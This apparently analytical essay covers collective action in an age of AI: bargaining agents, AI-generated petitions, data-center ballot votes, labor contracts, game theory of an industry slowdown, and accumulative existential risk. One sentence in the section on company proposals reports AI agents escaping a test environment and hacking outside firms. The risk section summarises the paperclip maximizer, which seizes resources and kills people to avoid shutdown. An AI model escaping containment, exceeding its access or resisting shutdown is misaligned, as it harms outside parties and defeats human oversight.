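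Suppose a $300,000 filter on a factory would give 10,000 residents cleaner air worth $50 to each of them. Together they would gain $200,000 by paying for it. But if reaching an agreement costs each resident $60 in time and fees, bargaining would cost $600,000 in total, so they would not attempt it. If AI agents cut that cost to $1 each, the residents would gain $190,000.

Making bargaining easier solves only part of the collective action problem, although Krier says agents that formed coalitions this way would solve it instantly. An agent that serves only its owner has reason to claim that the owner doesn't care about clean air, so that the neighbors will pay. The agents could prevent this by agreeing to pay $30 each only if all 10,000 join, but then any resident could threaten to block the deal unless they got a discount.

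Krier proposes a solution for a similar case, where homeowners are selling their consent to a developer. Each homeowner privately enters the minimum payment they would accept, and software turns these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. Exaggerating could then cause the deal to fail. But if the highest minimum sets the price, the person who entered it can still gain by exaggerating a little.

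A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog replied that a world of contracts for everything might favor people with better agents, "i.e. the rich." Krier suggests that governments could pay for basic agents, as they pay for public defenders, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But agents, unlike phones, would bargain against each other, so even a slightly better one could win a larger share of every deal.

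Bargaining would still be unequal even if everyone had equally good agents. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer who needs cash might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little. He would therefore settle some community questions by equal votes. He also relies on democratic governments to decide who starts with which rights, and on courts to enforce the deals. The plan does not cover people who want to cause a catastrophe, because nobody can bargain with them.

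Nobody has tried this on the scale Krier imagines. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a program to develop AI agents that can organize, negotiate and check agreements for people (Obadia, 2026).

### When participation costs almost nothing

Some of the effort that AI removes is useful. A reader's comment on Krier's essay gives the example of job applications, where AI makes it trivial to send customized resumes, so employers have more trouble telling who is a good match. Officials could have the same problem with letters and petitions.

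Suppose 30,000 people in a district oppose a new parking rule and 30,000 oppose a hospital closure. Only 1,000 feel strongly about parking, but 10,000 do about the hospital. If writing a letter takes an evening, perhaps a tenth of those who feel strongly will write one, and nobody else will. Their local official gets 100 letters about parking and 1,000 about the hospital, and can see which matters more to residents. If AI can write and send a letter in seconds, a third of all opponents might use it. The official then gets 10,000 letters about each and can't tell from the count which matters more.

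An official who can't tell the two issues apart may ignore the messages about both, especially if some of the senders could be fake. Signatures have a similar problem if their number depends on which campaign has the more persuasive chatbot. People who care strongly then have to show it in a way that still takes time or money, such as attending a meeting, donating or going on strike. This favors people with more of either, and it could make protests more disruptive.

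Officials can partly avoid the problem by giving less weight to the number of letters. AI can help them find new arguments or local facts in the letters, which are useful even if the sender made little effort. They can also consult a random sample of citizens, which campaigns can't enlarge by sending more mail. Weinberg (2026) argues that AI could make structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, but that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it.

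### AI and ballot initiatives

Officials can ignore a petition, but in some countries enough valid signatures force a public vote. Altman regards such initiatives as "safety valves" that let people change policy without unrest, provided public debate is informed and civic groups are strong. He expects AI to produce a "torrent of proposals" while weakening both conditions, because each voter will hear a different private argument and slow-moving unions and community groups will struggle to keep up.

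He illustrates this with a fictional European country in 2029. A campaign with hidden backers uses AI to draft an initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants, collect the signatures within days and invent thousands of local supporters. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow.

This is a scenario, and winning might not be so easy. In the persuasion experiments, AI's effect on opinions mostly faded within months, and opponents could use the same tools. Altman proposes a compulsory delay between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, with organized public debate in between, which would be more effective if AI's influence fades in that time. He also recommends labels on AI-made political content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns and publicly funded AI tools for civic groups. Requiring more signatures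 would be simpler, but it would hurt groups without good AI the most.

### Who is left out and who runs the tools

The initiative in Altman's story is a success for collective action, at least for its supporters. Translation, legal drafting and volunteer scheduling work just as well for a group that wants to expel its neighbors as for one that wants to house them. AI companies can train their models to refuse to help plan violence, but a campaign to exclude people may be legal. An AI mediator that helped the factions of an armed movement settle their differences could make the movement more dangerous to everyone else.

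Suppose two groups could each gain 10 units by taking over land that a third group uses, and the third group would lose 30. If each of the two would lose 12 units working out a joint plan, they leave the land alone. If AI cuts that loss to 1, they each come out 9 ahead, and the third group loses 30. But if the third group has a legal right to the land and a court will enforce it, the other two would have to offer at least 30 for something worth 20 to them, so they make no deal. Easier bargaining makes this conflict worse only if the third group lacks rights that the others must respect.

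The owner of an AI mediator also has power over what people agree on. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing how the Habermas Machine counts its simulated votes could amplify minority voices. An operator could use the same setting to favor an ally, so participants would need a way to check it. For personal agents, Page thinks the good outcome requires agents that serve their own users, and enough competition and transparency to limit the influence of AI companies. *The Coasean Singularity?* adds that results will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent confined to one platform could not look for a better deal elsewhere.

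Community Notes shows how quickly a few operators can dominate a shared tool. X began accepting AI-written notes in 2025. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), these notes made up 7.4 percent of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, but raters approved 18 percent of them, more than double the rate for human-written notes. Indicator found that by May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes. It also reported that people had already been contributing less since X launched its Grok chatbot, although researchers have not established that Grok was the cause. If people leave the writing to a few bots, they may get more corrections, but fewer people will practice working out a fair account with those they disagree with.

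## Public opposition to AI and agreements to slow it

People are now organizing against AI, which tests whether they can still act together. In 2026, many American towns voted against data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Unions have won limits on AI in their contracts, and leaders of AI companies have asked for help slowing AI down. So far, the towns and unions have won more binding rules than the companies have.

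### Local votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, people in 10 US states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require an extra review for certain developments.

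Nine of the 40 defeats were only advisory. The other 31 had practical consequences, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and that four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes use. Opponents worried about water, noise and land as well as electricity costs and local control, the concerns that Betz (2026) highlights in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

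Such votes often take place because opponents have already organized, so these places aren't a fair sample of American towns. But the opposition is widespread. Trapnell cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Data Center Watch had counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier. The firm also found that at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, had been delayed or canceled in those three months.

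These campaigns had several advantages. A planned building is visible to everyone in town, the people who stop it get most of the benefit, and voting is secret and takes little effort. Companies also need land, power and permits, which gives residents leverage even if AI could do all their jobs. Because only registered voters can take part, opponents can't dismiss the result as the work of fake accounts.

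Stopping a data center does not necessarily slow AI, however, because a developer that loses in one town can try the next. Towns whose residents want fewer data centers everywhere face a free-rider problem, since a town that accepts one collects the tax revenue while the others hold out. Many voters may also have been objecting to their electricity bills rather than to AI.

### Strikes and labor contracts

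Unions have more direct influence over how employers use AI. In 2023, about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI-written text as source material, a practice that might have reduced writers' pay and credit. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won rules on consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated port equipment.

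These workers went on strike while employers still needed them, an advantage that better AI could erode. Their contracts are enforceable, but they expire, and only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. The contracts also restrict how particular employers use AI without limiting what AI companies develop.

### Civil disobedience and violence

Groups that want to stop AI altogether have found it much harder to attract people. Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area activist group, demands a permanent international ban on AI development. On February 22, 2025, its members chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting from the sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining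 Doors*.

A jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, on four misdemeanor charges, and the judge dismissed one on free-speech grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and would serve about seven. About 20 protesters came to the group's press conference.

Kaufmyn began her sentence on August 14, 2026, and is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). However, KQED had earlier reported that another Stop AI member was booked into jail for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI, so Kaufmyn may only have been the first to serve a sentence. Also in August 2026, police removed about 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation, according to Wilkins's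 *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026).

Olson's theory helps explain the difference in size. A resident who blocks a data center gets a quieter neighborhood. A protester who goes to jail to stop AI makes that sacrifice alone, though stopping AI would affect everyone on Earth. The protester is also much less likely to succeed.

A few people have turned to violence or threats. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat against its staff. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers." A few days later, a man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt in either attack. These incidents are rare compared with the hundreds of peaceful campaigns, but they could reduce support for those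 campaigns.

### Does the issue divide the parties?

Worry about AI has not followed party lines closely. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. But 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, a gap that may partly reflect which party held the presidency.

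The data center votes went the same way in Republican Kansas and Democratic Illinois. In the 2026 primaries, opposition to data centers helped a Republican running for a county seat in Missouri and a progressive Democrat running for Congress in Michigan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. Fortune (2025) reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had expressed concern about data centers that year, even though President Trump was promoting them.

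This agreement may not last. Public responses to Covid-19 polarized after a brief period of unity, and politicians have started attacking each other over data centers. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes Trump defending the industry. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers." If voters come to see opposition to data centers as a Democratic cause, Republicans who dislike them may become less willing to say so.

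### Why AI companies struggle to slow down alone

Companies that fear the effects of their own technology face a different collective action problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. The table shows this as a game between two companies that face the same choices. The numbers are one company's payoffs.

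| What the company does | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Races, with a penalty of 2 for racing alone | 2 | 1 |

Without the penalty, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. The penalty turns this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a company does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race.

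Let p be the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will pause. Pausing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so pausing is better if p is above 50 percent. But a company might race in secret. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability d, the expected penalty is f = 2d, and pausing is better only if:

p > 1/f

With an 80 percent chance of detection, the company needs to be more than 62.5 percent sure of its rival. With a 60 percent chance, it needs to be more than 83 percent sure. If the chance of detection is 50 percent or less, no amount of trust is enough. Better inspection therefore lets companies that trust each other less reach an agreement.

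An agreement among more companies requires each to have more trust in each of the others. Suppose six companies agree to pause, the penalty for cheating is certain, and if any one cheats, the others get the same payoffs as a company that pauses alone. Each company would need to be a little over 87 percent sure that each of the other five would pause, if it treated their choices as independent.

If a law penalized every company that raced, not just one that raced alone, companies would not need to trust each other to pause. With a guaranteed penalty of 2, a company that raced against a racing rival would get −1, compared with 0 for pausing. It should then pause whether it expects its rival to race or to pause.

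Companies might also keep a promise because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose there is no penalty for cheating, but each company will pause until the other races and then race in every later round. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in each later round, so the agreement can last if the chance of another round is always above one-third. The prospect of later rounds provides little restraint if a company thinks that one big lead would win the race permanently.

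Fear of a disaster could deter racing too. If a lone racer had a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that took 10 units from each company, its expected payoff would fall from 4 to 2. But the expected payoff of the company that paused would also fall, from 0 to −2. If the payoff of 1 when both race already includes such dangers, a company should pause only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will too.

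### What the companies have proposed

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (the "frontier" is the most advanced AI), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324 after publication, including those of chief executives and chief scientists.

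Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for a way to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Still, the letter helped make it common knowledge among employees of rival companies that they shared a concern. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no company had solved AI safety well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

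Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In the game, that step corresponds to raising the chance of detection, and Amodei calls it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

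Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. But their support is weak evidence of what they would do. In every version of the game above without a disaster, a company does better if its rival pauses, so it has reason to praise a pause even if it plans to race. Letting in inspectors or delaying a model is more convincing because the company gives something up.

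On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four levels of checks on the companies, including outside assessments and independent board-level oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding," but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei described it as only "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026).

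In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside companies
- a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI
- wider measures to control the pace of development

One proposal is for companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training and said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following the plan voluntarily.

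### Talks between the United States and China

A US law could restrain American companies, but it would not apply to Chinese ones. In September 2026, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

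An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. This matters if some theorists are right that the expectation of advanced AI can be enough to provoke conflict. But the channel would not show whether either country was secretly training a more powerful model.

| Step in 2026 | What it committed anyone to do |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing. It asked the US government to support the development of tools. |
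| Amodei's September call | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. The other steps were proposals. |
| White House Accord | Six companies voluntarily accepted controls, audits and board oversight. |
| Amodei's November plan | Nothing legally binding. Anthropic took some voluntary first steps. |
| US–China talks | The governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit on AI development. |

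The US government has shown that it can restrict AI companies when it wants to. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models because of officials' concerns. These measures controlled who could use finished models, which is easier to check than how fast a company is developing new ones.

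### Objections to the plans

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. A safety law that cost $50 million a year to follow would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to companies that train the most powerful models.

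In September, Sacks had argued that the companies could slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). But in the prisoner's dilemma, a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

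Sacks wanted companies to face product liability instead of a government approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability can work like the penalty in the game, because a company that rushes out a dangerous model may have to pay for the damage. It would deter companies less if the worst damage exceeded everything they own, since a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest. Sacks may not see this as a serious problem, since he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

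Others want rules but don't want AI companies to write them. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that a slowdown can help the leader keep its lead. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) criticizes both Trump's opposition to regulation and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

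The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks the November plan doesn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. The disagreement is largely about how long safety research will take, which nobody can measure in advance.

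### Would political division prevent an agreement?

Division could make it difficult for the United States to approve an international agreement. A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so it usually needs votes from both parties. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it. Barack Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program in 2015 without a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump also revoked a 2023 executive order by Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government.

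Expecting a reversal can also discourage the other country from joining. Suppose China's leaders are 90 percent sure that the current US president will keep an agreement to pause. They also think there is a 50 percent chance that the other party will win the next election, and an 80 percent chance that it would then withdraw. The chance that the agreement survives is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 54 percent. In the assurance game, that would barely justify pausing even if cheating were certain to be detected and punished. If both US parties supported the agreement, and the other party had only a 10 percent chance of withdrawing after winning, the agreement's chance of surviving would be 85.5 percent.

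Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman," so some Republicans might reject a plan from him that they would have considered from someone else. Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about whether to accept a modest law now or hold out for a complete pause, and about how much say AI companies should have.

But parties that dislike each other can still agree on particular policies. In 2010, when American politics was already highly polarized, the Senate approved the New START nuclear arms treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26. In 2022, it voted 69 to 27 for an international agreement to reduce the use of certain greenhouse gases. In July 2025, it voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote preserved states' power to regulate AI, and agreeing to preserve that power is easier than agreeing on what the regulations should say.

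Division at home can even strengthen a negotiator's position. The political scientist Robert Putnam pointed out in 1988 that a government can extract concessions by credibly saying that its legislature would reject anything weaker. This works only if the other side still thinks some agreement could pass, and if the two countries' legislatures don't demand incompatible terms.

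## How separate disruptions could build into a general breakdown

If companies and governments can't agree to slow AI down, harm may build up gradually rather than come as a single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how manipulation, job losses, surveillance and other harms could weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

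### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and energy to make more paperclips, and each gain makes further gains easier. It kills people because they might switch it off.

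Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually reduce a society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen without a superintelligent system. She compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
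|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems with limited effects |
| Spread | Quickly reaches almost every part of society | Starts in particular sectors, where harms then combine |
| Timing | Abrupt | Years of weakening, then a trigger |

Kasirzadeh thinks some of AI's harmful effects on jobs, privacy and discrimination could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat existential risk as a separate subject, as people who study these effects often do.

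### Four stages of a breakdown

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She divides a breakdown into four stages, which a banking crisis can illustrate:

1. **Disturbance.** An AI system at one bank makes an error and sells a large number of bonds too cheaply.
2. **Spread.** Automated systems at other banks see the price fall and sell their own bonds.
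3. **Amplification.** The falling price makes every bank that holds these bonds look weaker, so lenders demand their money back and the banks have to sell even more.
4. **Critical transition.** Several banks run out of cash and lending stops. Correcting the original error no longer helps, because the banks are now short of money and nobody trusts them.

Most disturbances never get past the second stage. The hypothesis depends on the claim that AI will cause more of them to do so, by creating more disturbances and by weakening whatever normally contains them. Kasirzadeh focuses on the economy, politics and the military, where trouble in one can cause trouble in the others.

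### The "perfect storm" scenario

She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called the perfect storm MISTER. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost every daily activity.

By then, personalized propaganda and fake recordings have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power and communication systems. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves.

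The economy is also fragile. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political and corporate resistance has kept governments from funding an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems. AI trading systems react to one another so fast that markets can crash without warning.

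Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts disrupt essential services, and the already unstable financial markets collapse. People protest and riot. Years of disinformation have left them suspicious of one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI errors that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may collapse irreversibly.

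The scenario shows how the harms might combine but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Some of its background conditions, such as the loss of 40 percent of jobs, go far beyond present evidence. Its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, could cause a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't clearly show that the earlier weakening made the difference.

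### Where distrust makes a difference

Distrust among citizens has its main effect after a disruption, when people have to cooperate to recover. The cyberattack, the blackout and the market crash could all happen even if citizens trusted one another, although panic could deepen the crash.

For example, engineers usually restart a failed grid in sections, and may need households to leave heaters and appliances off so that the grid doesn't fail again. This is an assurance problem, because many people would comply if they believed the instructions and expected their neighbors to comply too. A fake announcement, or a rumor that another district is getting all the power, could lead enough people to turn their appliances on that the grid fails again. Requests not to hoard food or withdraw large amounts of cash are vulnerable in the same way.

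Governments can also fail to coordinate with each other. They could share spare equipment and information about the attack, but each might keep what it has in case its own crisis gets worse. If nobody knows who carried out the attack, a government may blame a rival and retaliate.

Without the distrust, the blackouts and the crash would still happen, but people would probably repair the damage sooner and war would be less likely. Social division is therefore an existential risk factor in this scenario, not the original cause. How much it matters depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. Ord thought Covid-19 brought people together for only a few months, but a few months would be long enough to end many blackouts.

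### A simple model of feedback

Suppose a shock causes an amount of harm x, and each round of harm causes g times as much again in the next round. If a blackout does $10 billion of damage and g is 0.5, the next round does $5 billion, the one after that $2.5 billion, and so on. When g is below 1:

Total harm = x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

| g | Total harm | Rounds until new harm falls below a tenth of the shock |
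|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5x | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10x | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20x | 45 |
| 1 or more | No limit | Never |

Distrust mostly affects g, because it influences what happens after the shock. How much harm distrust adds depends on how fragile the society already is. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases total harm by 11 percent, from 2x to about 2.2x, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles total harm. A slow loss of trust could therefore seem almost harmless for years and then become very dangerous.

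If g is 1.1, harm in the model grows without limit, but a response that immediately lowers g to 0.8 keeps the total to 5x. If the same response comes only after ten rounds of harm, counting the shock itself as the first, the total is about 25x. Emergency aid, bank guarantees and honest public information could all help lower g.

If g is fixed, the damage from separate shocks adds up. The total might be worse if g rises with the amount of unrepaired damage. Suppose g is 0.8 while unrepaired damage is at most 20 units, but rises to 1.1 above that level because hospitals, banks and emergency services run out of reserves. A shock of 3 units then causes 15 units of damage and stops. If an identical shock comes before any repairs, the total passes 20 and keeps growing. The society can contain the second shock only if it has already repaired at least two-thirds of the damage from the first.

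Nobody has measured g for a society, and it may not be a single number, since blackouts, bank failures and riots do different kinds of harm and spread in different ways. "No limit" isn't literal either, because a society has only so much to lose and even severe panics usually die down.

### Resistance, institutions and differences between countries

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out most of what could lower g. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

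His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which people destroyed threshing machines. He acknowledges that their direct effects were often short-lived. These examples are better evidence that people resist disruptive technology than that their resistance succeeds.

The critique is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she argues that societies start with some ability to correct themselves but that this ability declines. She also mentions resistance, but as something that can make matters worse. In one of her examples, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further.

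There is evidence that public resistance can reduce harm, but also that it can lead to more surveillance. The huge Pride march in Budapest made a ban difficult to enforce, while Chinese police bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Resistance seems more likely to reduce harm where a government needs public support or courts can overrule it.

Institutions can also soften a shock before anyone protests. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's worker protections and social security could help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy might let it intervene quickly. The United States has relied more on voluntary rules. He therefore expects the speed and effects of AI's spread to differ between countries. Early decisions can also set a country's course for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act did in 1846 by settling a dispute over the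 width of railway tracks.

These differences matter because a worldwide collapse requires many regions to fail. If each of five regions had a 30 percent chance of breaking down, independently of the others, the chance of all five failing would be about 0.2 percent. If they all relied on the same AI systems and financial markets, so that any failure hit all of them, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. Kasirzadeh stresses how closely connected the modern world is, and notes that Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the rival blocs in her scenario, which she treats as a source of instability, use separate technology, and this might also keep some failures from spreading.

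### The social singularity

"Technological singularity" usually means a point at which AI starts improving so quickly that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that society could change abruptly before then because people expect the singularity to happen, and he calls this change a social singularity. The reaction would have to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation wouldn't count.

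He bases this partly on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. By contrast, if enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may stop companies from building it, and the prediction will not come true.

Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists," whose income depends on the technology, and groups it has harmed. He does not assume that AI's opponents would win. A government might crush the opposition and delay change for decades, or a revolution might turn against AI companies and researchers. People could also ignore the warnings. He thinks the timing would be very hard to predict, and cites Kuran's work on surprise revolutions and Granovetter's on thresholds.

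A social singularity could therefore make catastrophe less likely or just change its form. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an accumulative breakdown if people do nothing, and a backlash cuts this to 5 percent but creates a separate 3 percent chance of a catastrophic war over AI. The total risk falls to about 8 percent. If the chance of war is 7 percent, the total rises to about 12 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a backlash seems more likely to help if people can win through elections, courts and labor contracts, because people who expect to lose there have more reason to turn to violence.

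Jedlička makes a good case that a smooth slide into disaster is unlikely, but he does not show that disaster itself is unlikely. He notes that societies have often escaped technological traps, but warns that they may not do so again if AI becomes more capable than people. He also accepts that a gradual decline could last a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

### The technology outages of November 2026

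Between November 11 and 17, 2026, so many important computer systems failed that some people thought a wider breakdown had begun. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main failures and the explanations that companies and officials gave. The table adds details from later statements.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
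|---|---|---|
| November 11 or 12 | Microsoft email and workplace tools | An undetected defect in a network fix from the summer, plus heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| November 13 | Air traffic communications, grounding flights across the US | Incompatible routers and a recent cable upgrade |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments and online banking | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
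| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, including security patches |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. A cyberattack did hit an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but it was a separate incident.

Many people suspected a common cause anyway. Sabin (2026) reports in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that the most popular theory was that all the incidents were connected, and that more than half of posts about the Chase outage linked it to other disruptions. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the incidents weren't connected. Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said it was unclear whether there was "some malignant activity." Lichtenberg (2026)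 reports in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News he believed AI was responsible, but called the incidents "all individually unrelated" in the same interview.

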